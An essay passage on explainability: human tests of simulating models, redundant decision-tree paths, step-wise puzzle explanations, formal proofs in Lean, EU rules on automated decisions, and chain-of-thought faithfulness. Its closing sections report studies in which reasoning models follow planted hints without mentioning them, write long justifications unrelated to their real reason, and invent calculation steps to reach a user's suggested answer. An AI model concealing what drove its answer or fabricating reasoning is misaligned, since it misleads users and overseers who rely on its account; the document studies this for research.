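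Six experiments varied the number of rules (from 2 to 10), the length of each rule, how often the same conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the reader had to take in. Participants generally answered more slowly as complexity increased. New concepts could add around 20 seconds and greater length around 10, while repeated conditions made little difference. Participants were also slower, by about 8 seconds for meals and 13 for medicines, when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time. Defining terms to tidy up a set of rules may therefore make the rules harder to use.

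None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and had excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of 900 recruits. The result therefore applies to people who could already do the task and were willing to take their time. Even these participants were slower and less accurate when asked whether a change in the input would change the output.

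### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

People who run a model by hand usually want to know when to follow its advice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people decide. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighborhood with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, while others had one with eight. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models made the same predictions for ordinary ones, so only the presentation could explain any difference.

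The two-input model was simple enough to memorize:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of twelve apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. People who could see the two weights guessed the model's predictions best (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times). People who could see all eight weights guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no weights.

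Being able to simulate the model didn't make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-input model deviated from its predictions about as far as people with the hidden eight-input model did (p = 0.5). On average, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's figure. They reported slightly more confidence in the simple visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment did not reproduce this difference.

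The last two apartments were unusual. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high because the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that sold for $649,000. The two-input model priced it at $1,190,000, and people with no model estimated its price more accurately than people with one.

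A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people saw the model first, and those who could see the weights were again worse at correcting it. This disadvantage disappeared among participants who saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

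Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the unusual apartment because the displayed numbers overloaded them. The results fit this explanation, but the warning identified exactly what to check, so it would probably have helped with other kinds of inattention too. Giving such a warning also requires knowing beforehand which cases the model will get wrong.

The researchers knew from the weights that a small apartment with three bathrooms would get an absurd price, because the model added $350,000 per bathroom. The same transparency helped people examining the model for weaknesses and hindered people using it on one case after another. This is a strong reason to show a model's workings to auditors and developers, and a weaker one to show them to every user by default. These findings come from one kind of model and one task, though, and doctors or judges might behave differently.

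### Estimating instead of calculating

More recent experiments suggest that people often don't retrace the steps even when they can see them. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Participants saw a simpler model that stood in for the network, which was either a tree with two or three levels, a list of three or six weights, or a mixture of trees and weights. The researchers chose cases so that the simpler model agreed with the network 90 percent of the time, so anyone who followed it perfectly would have scored about 90 percent.

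Participants scored 79 percent on mushrooms and 75 percent on wines with the tree in view, and 64 percent on both from memory. Those given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view, which suggests they were not doing the arithmetic. In an earlier part of the study, 24 students had described their reasoning aloud. Some multiplied roughly and ignored the smaller terms, while others skipped the multiplication and noted only whether each weight was positive or negative. One said "the exact math involved is too complicated for me", which made borderline cases hard to decide.

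Participants also had to change one input to reverse the network's decision, as a rejected loan applicant would want to do. On wines, they succeeded 44 percent of the time with weights and 27 percent with trees. They failed partly because the simple models' thresholds often differed from the network's, so someone could retrace the tree correctly and cross its threshold without changing the network's decision. These rates come from the better participants, since Bin Rawshan and colleagues had excluded another 300 people who failed a simple test of whether they understood the display.

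People can also predict a system whose steps they have never seen. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 Americans political posts in the order chosen by one of 25 algorithms. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. On average, they were right 85 percent of the time when the algorithm followed a single, familiar idea and applied it much as they would have themselves. For the other algorithms they averaged 54 percent, where chance was 50.

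An algorithm's complexity had surprisingly little effect on whether people could predict its results. A large language model that ranked posts by writing quality fell into the predictable group, while an algorithm that counted words like "I" and "my" fell into the other. This was despite the fact that nobody could retrace the language model's calculations, while counting the pronouns was easy for anyone who knew the rule. Some people predicted well with the wrong rule in mind, because posts with many likes, for example, also tend to have many views. About 8 percent of participants scored at least 80 percent although their description of the algorithm matched it weakly or not at all. Correct predictions are therefore poor evidence that someone has followed an algorithm's steps.

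*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested this more directly by asking people to predict an AI's decisions about time series and to put its rule into words. The two abilities did not always go together. This may be partly because abstract patterns are hard to describe in a sentence or two. The scoring was lenient, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct rule.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

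Slack and colleagues trained their models on invented data with inputs called a, b and c, and the aliens served a similar purpose. This is sensible if the aim is to measure only whether people can follow steps, but it keeps them from using the knowledge a real user would have. Like the loan applicant whose inputs were labeled A, B and C, someone who multiplies −85 by −2.42 can't tell whether −85 is right.

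A person also needs outside knowledge to judge whether a step makes sense, as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model showed. None of the simulation tests measures this understanding, and a high score would not guarantee it.

Nearly all the participants were members of the public who took part online for a few dollars. They are a reasonable substitute for people who apply for loans or scroll through posts, but not for the defense attorney whom Slack and colleagues imagine checking a client's risk score. An attorney would have more at stake and more time. But it isn't obvious that experts would do better at the arithmetic, and none of these studies tested them on it.

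The inputs may be a further obstacle. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) turn a game-playing neural network into a decision tree and ask people to infer from the tree which move the program will make. For games such as MsPacman, another neural network first reduces the screen to 16 numbers, and the tree branches on those. A person who follows every branch retraces only the steps after this other network, which is a black box.

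### How often researchers test explanations on people

Tests like these are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user test" or "human evaluation" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254, had tested their method on people.

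The true share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues didn't read the other 18,001 papers. Their search terms did not include "user study", the phrase Slack and colleagues use in their abstract. Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had missed nine tests out of ten, the share would be only 7 percent. They also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that only one in five had involved real users. That figure is probably a better guide to the more prominent research.

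Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Others just asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained obvious errors. Asking participants is inadequate because people in the apartment experiments expressed more confidence in the clear model but didn't use it any better. Some papers with no human test treated their method as explainable by design and therefore not in need of one, but the results for logistic regression suggest that testing is still needed.

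Cost is one reason for the shortage, and some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. The language model reads an explanation and predicts what the explained system will do, and a correct prediction counts in the explanation's favor. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can make its prediction without using the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is not evidence about whether the explanation would help a person.

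## Is a complete record of the steps enough?

A complete record of a system's steps lets people retrace an answer, but it can be too long for anyone to read or include steps that had no effect on the result. Such steps occur even in short decision trees, the easiest models to run by hand in Slack and colleagues' experiment. People can also understand an answer through steps that the system never took.

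### Steps that made no difference

Suppose the bank from the loan example replaces its formula with a decision tree. The tree first tests whether the applicant owns a home. On either branch, it refuses anyone with more than three late payments. It approves all remaining homeowners, but approves the remaining non-owners only if they have spent at least five years in their current job.

A home owner with five late payments applies. The path through the tree is "owns a home, more than three late payments, refuse". The program carried out both tests, so this record is faithful. But the applicant might well conclude that owning a home contributed to the refusal, even though the bank refuses everyone with more than three late payments.

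Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give a precise way to find the tests that mattered. A set of facts about a case is a sufficient reason for the answer if every possible case that shares those facts gets the same answer, whatever else is true of it. The reason is minimal if it stops being sufficient as soon as someone removes any fact from it. In symbols, let κ be the model, v the case and c the answer. A set X of inputs is sufficient if

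for every possible case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every input i in X, then κ(x) = c

and it is minimal if no smaller set within X has this property. For decision trees, Izza and colleagues use the conditions on the path instead of the exact values. The home owner's minimal reason is therefore "more than three late payments" and not "exactly five late payments". They call a path redundant if it tests any input that its minimal reason leaves out.

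To find a minimal reason, their program tries removing each input on the path and checks whether this opens a path to a different answer. Home ownership can be removed because both paths to approval still require three or fewer late payments. The late payments must stay, since without them a home owner could reach approval. In the bank's tree, four of the five paths are redundant.

| Path | Answer | Minimal reason |
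|---|---|---|
| Owner, more than 3 late payments | Refuse | More than 3 late payments |
| Owner, 3 or fewer late payments | Approve | The whole path |
| Non-owner, more than 3 late payments | Refuse | More than 3 late payments |
| Non-owner, 3 or fewer late payments, at least 5 years in job | Approve | 3 or fewer late payments, at least 5 years in job |
| Non-owner, 3 or fewer late payments, under 5 years in job | Refuse | Non-owner, under 5 years in job |

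The bank could improve the tree by testing late payments first, which would leave two redundant paths out of four. No order of tests would remove every redundant path, because an applicant with few late payments needs either a home or five years in the job, and the tree has to test one of these before the other. More generally, Izza and colleagues prove that if the right answer is yes whenever at least one of m conditions holds, every tree that always gives the right answer has a path with m tests where one test would have been enough.

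Redundancy is common in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, one of which, from the company Interpretable AI, is meant to produce trees that people can understand. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in that program's trees were redundant, compared with 46.9 percent for the other program. The share was 55 to 75 percent in published trees from two programs that search for the best tree with few branches. One of these published trees classifies tic-tac-toe boards, and one of its paths tests five squares although two of them are enough to determine the answer. All 24 example trees that Izza and colleagues list from textbooks and other publications have at least one redundant path.

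In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) quote the statistician Leo Breiman's remark that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+". Their later paper concludes that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. That conclusion depends heavily on the definition. In trees with at most six tests on a path, the redundant paths usually contained only one or two needless tests, which would take a reader a few seconds to read. The risk of misleading people seems more serious. Izza and colleagues worry that a doctor reading such a path could lose sight of the symptoms crucial to the diagnosis.

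In one deep tree trained on thyroid data, a path was 40 tests long, while its minimal reasons used only five or six inputs. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a deep tree may test the same input several times, but few people reading the path would guess which inputs determined the answer.

Minimal reasons also have drawbacks. An applicant can check the path against the facts of their own case, but they would need the whole tree to check every route to approval and confirm that late payments alone were enough. One case can also have several minimal reasons. Izza and colleagues found 39 for one path of ten tests, so somebody has to choose which one to show. "Every possible case" may also include cases that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, unless someone rules them out beforehand.

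The path records what happened in one run. A person who wants to know what mattered needs the minimal reason, which is a fact about the model.

### Easy steps that the solver did not take

Researchers have used minimal reasons to explain the answers to puzzles, timetables and other constraint problems. In a constraint problem, a program called a solver looks for values that satisfy a list of rules. In one logic puzzle, for example, the solver must use clues to work out which pasta and sauce each diner in a restaurant ordered, and at what price. A solver may combine facts and rules in any way that leads to the answer, so a record of its work can be very hard to follow.

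Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020), in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, therefore use a program that derives the solution again in steps that should be easy for a person, instead of showing that record. Each step consists of some facts already established, some rules, and the new facts that follow from them. To build a step, the program assumes that a fact to be explained is false, which contradicts the established facts and the rules. It then discards facts and rules until it has a minimal set that still produces the contradiction, and uses that set as the explanation.

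Many different steps may be available at any point, so the program gives each one a cost:

cost = base + number of facts used + 5 × number of rules used

The base is 0 for a step that uses a single built-in rule, such as "each sauce goes with exactly one pasta". It is 100 for a step that combines several built-in rules, and 100 for every clue. If the program knows that the arrabiata sauce came with farfalle, it can conclude that the sauce didn't come with any other pasta, and this step scores 0 + 1 + 5 = 6. A step that uses one clue, one built-in rule and two facts scores 100 + 2 + 10 = 112. The program takes the step with the lowest score, adds the new facts to the grid and recalculates the scores, because a difficult conclusion can become easy once more of the grid is filled in.

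The program explained each of ten puzzles in 83 to 122 steps. About four-fifths of the steps used a single built-in rule, and none needed two clues at once. Explaining a puzzle took from 15 minutes to a few hours.

Some steps were still hard to follow. In the pasta puzzle, which came from someone who had got stuck on it, one step concludes that farfalle does not cost $8. It uses a clue that whoever ordered rotini paid either $8 more or $8 less than Damon, along with the facts that Damon did not eat farfalle and that neither capellini nor tagliolini costs $16. The program can expand this step into an argument by contradiction. If farfalle cost $8, Damon would not have paid $8, because he ate something else. Rotini would have to cost $16, because none of the other pastas could. But the clue would then require Damon to have paid $8. This deduction is no harder for a computer than the one about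 arrabiata sauce.

Bogaerts and colleagues chose the numbers in the cost formula based on their own observations of how such puzzles work. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, show why a general preference for small steps can favor a harder explanation. In one Sudoku, a number follows from either four filled cells and three rules or eight filled cells and one rule. The second explanation is larger but easier, because the reader only has to see which of the nine digits is missing.

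Foschini and colleagues had 30 people compare pairs of Sudoku steps, and a program adjusted how it scored steps to match each person's choices. After 10 comparisons, people still tended to prefer the smallest steps. After 30, they chose the program's steps over the smallest ones 70.7 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the steps people consider easy differ from the smallest ones. The study measured only which step people picked, so it doesn't show that they understood the solutions any better.

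None of these explanations makes a solution transparent if transparency requires that people can retrace the system's own steps. Some programs do show their own steps. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes s(CASP), which starts from a question and works backward through written rules to facts that support an answer. s(CASP) explains the answer by giving the trace of that derivation, which it can also put into everyday language. Researchers have used this method to advise doctors on chronic heart failure, much as MYCIN advised them on infections.

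A reconstructed route is still far more useful than most explanations produced after the fact. LIME's list of features, for example, can misdescribe the model. But each step in a reconstructed puzzle solution follows from the clues, so a reader who checks every step knows that the answer is right, however the solver found it. In expert-system researchers' terms, the reconstruction provides justification without transparency.

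A series of deductions can explain an answer only when the rules force that answer. Suppose a hospital's rules allow either of two nurses to take Friday's night shift, and the solver assigns one of them. No series of deductions leads from the rules to that nurse, because the other was an equally valid choice. The solver may have just tried the names in alphabetical order. A nurse who keeps getting the Friday shift has good reason to ask why, and only a record of what the solver did can show why. Bogaerts and colleagues accept this limit. When a solver has to search by trying out values, their method explains what follows from a given choice, but not the choice itself.

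### Proofs that nobody can read through

Mathematicians usually judge a theorem by its proof and don't much care how anyone found it. For most of history, they could read the proof. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used a computer for much of the checking.

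The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the four-color theorem as proved changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check every step. Nobody had done that for the computer's part of this proof. Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem, but he thought that people's reasons for believing it included something like an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius named Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a proof. He suggested that relying on a computer has the same form, even though we may have better grounds for trusting the computer.

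Programs called proof assistants have since improved those grounds. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, and Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain how it works in *Lean*. A person or an AI system writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the proof's author or any software that helped write it. The kernel is a much smaller thing to trust than a program written for one theorem.

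A complete record of the steps can still be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof only a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. It is no reason to doubt the real formal proof of the same theorem, a 13-million-line proof that Anthropic had announced. But nobody will confirm that proof by reading it, because reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days.

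A proof can be hard to understand for reasons other than its length. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked others to check one of his own proofs because he had "some small lingering doubts". According to slides from the Lean project (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and even simplified the argument "without fully understanding the proof". The blog Computational Complexity (2026) contrasts Scholze, who wanted to convince himself, with Thomas Hales, who used formal checking to convince everyone else that his proof about the densest way to stack spheres was correct. In both cases, people wanted certainty about an argument that a human had devised and could explain.

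When an AI writes a proof, there may be no person who understands it. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that month. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45 percent of them came with code that a computer could check. For these, a reader can be confident of the result before anyone has understood the argument.

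STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded by requiring each submission to its 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A video can't establish that a proof is correct, and an author could probably rehearse a passable talk on an argument they only half follow. Still, the conference is asking for a person who can explain the proof, separately from asking that the proof be correct.

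Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, is more hopeful. He holds that formal mathematics is easier to read than an ordinary paper, because a reader can click on any term to see its definition, and that AI can explain formal proofs to people. The first claim is plausible for individual steps, because a formal proof spells out everything, including the steps and specialist knowledge that an ordinary paper often omits. But this completeness also makes the proof long and, as Creel warned about long computations, a person might check every step and still not see how they work together.

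Most people who rely on a theorem don't need to see that. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify everything they build on. Lean removes much of that burden. A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about whole numbers and their powers, and harder for results that depend on pages of definitions.

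A checked proof also doesn't record how an AI system found it. The proof leads from axioms to the theorem, while the model's own steps led from a prompt to a string of text and may have included many failed attempts. As with the puzzles, the proof justifies the answer but leaves the system as opaque as before. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a valid proof is enough to establish the theorem, but decisions about loans and jobs rarely have a comparable justification.

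### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that Holzinger and colleagues were awaiting in 2017, took effect in 2018. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what this phrase means and ruled that a complete list of steps does not satisfy it.

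The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had calculated automatically that CK could not afford it. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet disclosed little more than a score and a statement that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". It argued that the rest was a trade secret. The score indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

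A court in Vienna asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should have disclosed. The expert listed nearly everything needed to retrace the calculation, including CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check whether the company had told the truth.

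The Court of Justice set a different standard, requiring a company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must provide the explanation even if the calculation is complex. The Court reasoned that people have a right to an explanation so that they can contest a decision, which they can't do unless they understand the reasons for it.

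The ruling doesn't forbid companies from disclosing a formula, and it refers only to complex ones. The three-part loan formula might well be acceptable if disclosed with the applicant's own figures, but the formula with 500 inputs almost certainly would not be, at least without further explanation.

The word "actually" also matters, because it rules out a simple account of some calculation other than the one used. If the calculation behind the refusal gave a different result from the one Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK, the company has to explain the difference. The Court therefore requires an explanation to be faithful as well as intelligible, though it leaves open how much detail a company may drop before a summary stops being faithful.

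The Court suggests that, for a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient for the company to describe how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. For example, the bank could tell the home owner with five late payments that it would have approved the loan if there had been three or fewer. This is more useful than the path through the tree because it leaves out the irrelevant fact of owning a home.

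Suppose a second applicant has five late payments, does not own a home and has spent two years in the same job. The tree would have approved the loan if the applicant had fewer late payments and more time in the job, but either change alone would still have led to a refusal. A bank that varied one fact at a time could therefore truthfully report that neither change would have helped. The record of the tree's path would not reveal the problem either, because the tree refused the loan before testing the applicant's time in the job. Someone who cleared the late payments and applied again would be refused for their short time in the job, a reason that the first record did not contain.

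A concise explanation does not let the applicant confirm that it is accurate. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false information. The Court of Justice partly addressed this problem in its answer on trade secrets. A company that believes the information is protected must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The official summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), presents the decision as a balance between the two sides' rights. In practice, the decision can mean that an official examines the full calculation while the applicant receives an account of it.

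The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar division for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically so that their operation is traceable. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not entitle them to the logs.

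Under the Act's 2024 text, the logging and transparency duties would apply to credit assessment from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act's credit assessment category also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank could therefore have to keep records of its scoring system but not, under that category, of a separate fraud check that rejected the applicant on its own.

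## Do a language model's written reasoning steps show how it reached its answer?

A language model's written reasoning steps only partly show how it reached its answer. They often contain work that the model used, but they can leave out whatever decided the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The 12 recent models tested mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of these cases, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, a user reading the steps would not have learned why the answer had changed.

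### Text that looks like a record

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates the next token from all the text so far, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its final answer.

Writing out steps helps a model because each token it writes becomes an input to its later calculations. If someone asks for 17 × 24, the model might first write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. It can then add these two numbers instead of doing the whole multiplication at once.

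A trace looks much like MYCIN's history tree because it gives the steps in order and in everyday language, and the model wrote them before it answered. But MYCIN's records listed the inferences themselves, while a trace contains only the tokens and not the billions of calculations a large reasoning model carries out for each one. The model also might not use what it has written. It could get 408 from the question alone, in which case the two smaller products made no difference.

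Many users don't see the trace. The newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models provide only a summary, which is easier to read but may leave out something in the trace, and users can't compare the two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet displayed its traces in 2025, and anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read the full trace.

### Adding a hint

To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, and the easiest way to know is to supply the influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. If a model switches on 30 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 12 of those 30 traces, its score is 12/30, or 40 percent. The other 70 questions don't count, because the hint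 apparently had no effect on them.

Young tested open-weight models from nine families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's open model. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models mentioned the hint in their traces 53.9 percent of the time when it gave the user's opinion, but only 35.5 percent of the time when it presented an option as the model's own earlier answer. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did.

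Young also searched for words that acknowledged a hint. About 87.5 percent of the traces contained such words, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young infers that models recognize a hint's influence and then suppress it in their answers. That may be too strong, since a final answer is usually much shorter than the trace and leaves out most of it. Someone who reads only the final answer will usually not see the hint acknowledged.

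Turpin and colleagues first used the test in 2023, on models not yet trained to reason at length. Some of their prompts attributed an answer to an authority. In others, the position of the correct answer followed a pattern across the worked examples. According to Young, these features consistently swayed the models' answers, but the models' written explanations never mentioned them.

Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. Another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, along with the correct answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 percent. For the class of hints that included the one about unauthorized access, the figures were 41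 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint in less than 2 percent of their traces. In one example, a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer came with a hint pointing to fish, which is wrong. The trace argued at length for fish without mentioning the hint. These models had learned to exploit hints, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the experiment shows that a long and detailed argument can have almost nothing to do with why the model chose its answer.

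### What a missing hint proves

These percentages depend heavily on how the traces are classified. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces: a keyword search, a keyword search supplemented by language models as judges, and a single language model. The overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for hints that gave the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than by chance. Methods might disagree, for example, about a trace that mentions a hint in passing, or one that argues against the hint and then adopts the hinted option anyway. Young concludes that faithfulness, measured this way, is not an objective property of a model. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 figures therefore doesn't show that models have become more faithful.

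The test can also count a switch that the hint didn't cause. If the hint is correct, a model that got the question wrong the first time may get it right the second time without using the hint, and there would be no reason for the trace to mention it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) makes a more basic objection. A network does many calculations in parallel, so any description of them in words has to select and compress. A trace that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. In experiments on multi-step questions, many traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. Models allowed to generate more text also mentioned hints much more often, up to 90 percent of the time in some settings. An unmentioned hint could still change the answer by changing what the model wrote in the trace,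 in which case the written steps helped produce the answer even though they left out the hint that influenced them.

This is a fair criticism of calling every such trace unfaithful, but an incomplete trace can be as bad as a false one for someone retracing an answer. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and one file contains a branch manager's note that the applicant seems unreliable. The model refuses the loan and writes three accurate paragraphs about income and late payments. If the note changed the decision, the applicant will spend the appeal arguing about late payments. The note would be a hidden step of the kind Brännström and colleagues warned about.

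### How Claude added 36 and 59

The hint test can detect only influences that researchers have planted. To find out what else a model does, they have to look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One of their examples is how the model adds 36 and 59.

The network added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other path used only the last digits: a part of the network that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 indicated that the total ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

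When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1" and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method, and it gives 95, but the researchers saw a different method in the network. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process that adjusted its parameters until the answers came out right.

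This example is weaker evidence against reasoning traces than it may seem. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. If the model had written out the digits first, the answer might have depended on them.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined the steps a model wrote before its answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the written steps were faithful, since the model did compute the square root of 64 internally. For a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote a value as if it had calculated it, but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

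In another version of the cosine problem, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backward from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model's written steps consistently ended at the new one. In the square-root problem, the model got the right result whatever the user suggested. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that such invented steps can be very convincing. A user with a calculator could have checked the cosine, but nothing in the text would have prompted them to.

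Other networks add in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and proposed that they add by combining two positions on it, somewhat like combining the positions of two clock hands. Goodfire describes an addition module that computes several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes that the sum has remainder 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. Those remainders also fit 4 and 24, so it needs others to identify 14. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but few people would add this way, so a model trained on human explanations is unlikely to describe it.

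### How circuit tracing works

The Claude findings come from a method called circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in detail in *Circuit Tracing*. A typical neuron in a network responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one by one doesn't help much. The researchers therefore train a stand-in for the neurons, made of units called features, only a few of which are active at any time. The stand-in learns to reproduce what the neurons contribute to the network. Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as the state of Texas. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

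The researchers calculate how much each feature active on a particular prompt contributed to later features and to the next token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the ones that matter least. The researchers then label each remaining feature by looking at texts that activate it, and group related features by hand. The result is a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the answer.

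The diagram describes the stand-in, so the researchers have to check it against the original model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features inside Claude and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude did use the step through Texas. LIME's lists of important inputs contain no intermediate steps to test in this way.

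Circuit tracing still leaves most of a model's computation unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even in those cases, they estimate they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A circuit diagram with its less important parts removed typically keeps a tenth of its features and explains about 20 percent less of the model's behavior.

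The stand-in is also an imperfect copy. When Ameisen and colleagues used one to replace the neurons of a small 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. For any single prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the two match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. Even when the outputs match, the steps may differ, so a circuit diagram can itself be unfaithful.

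The method also takes as given how the network moves information from one word to another, and does not explain why the network draws on some words rather than others. In the cosine problem, the researchers could show that the network used the user's figure of 4, but not why it used that figure.

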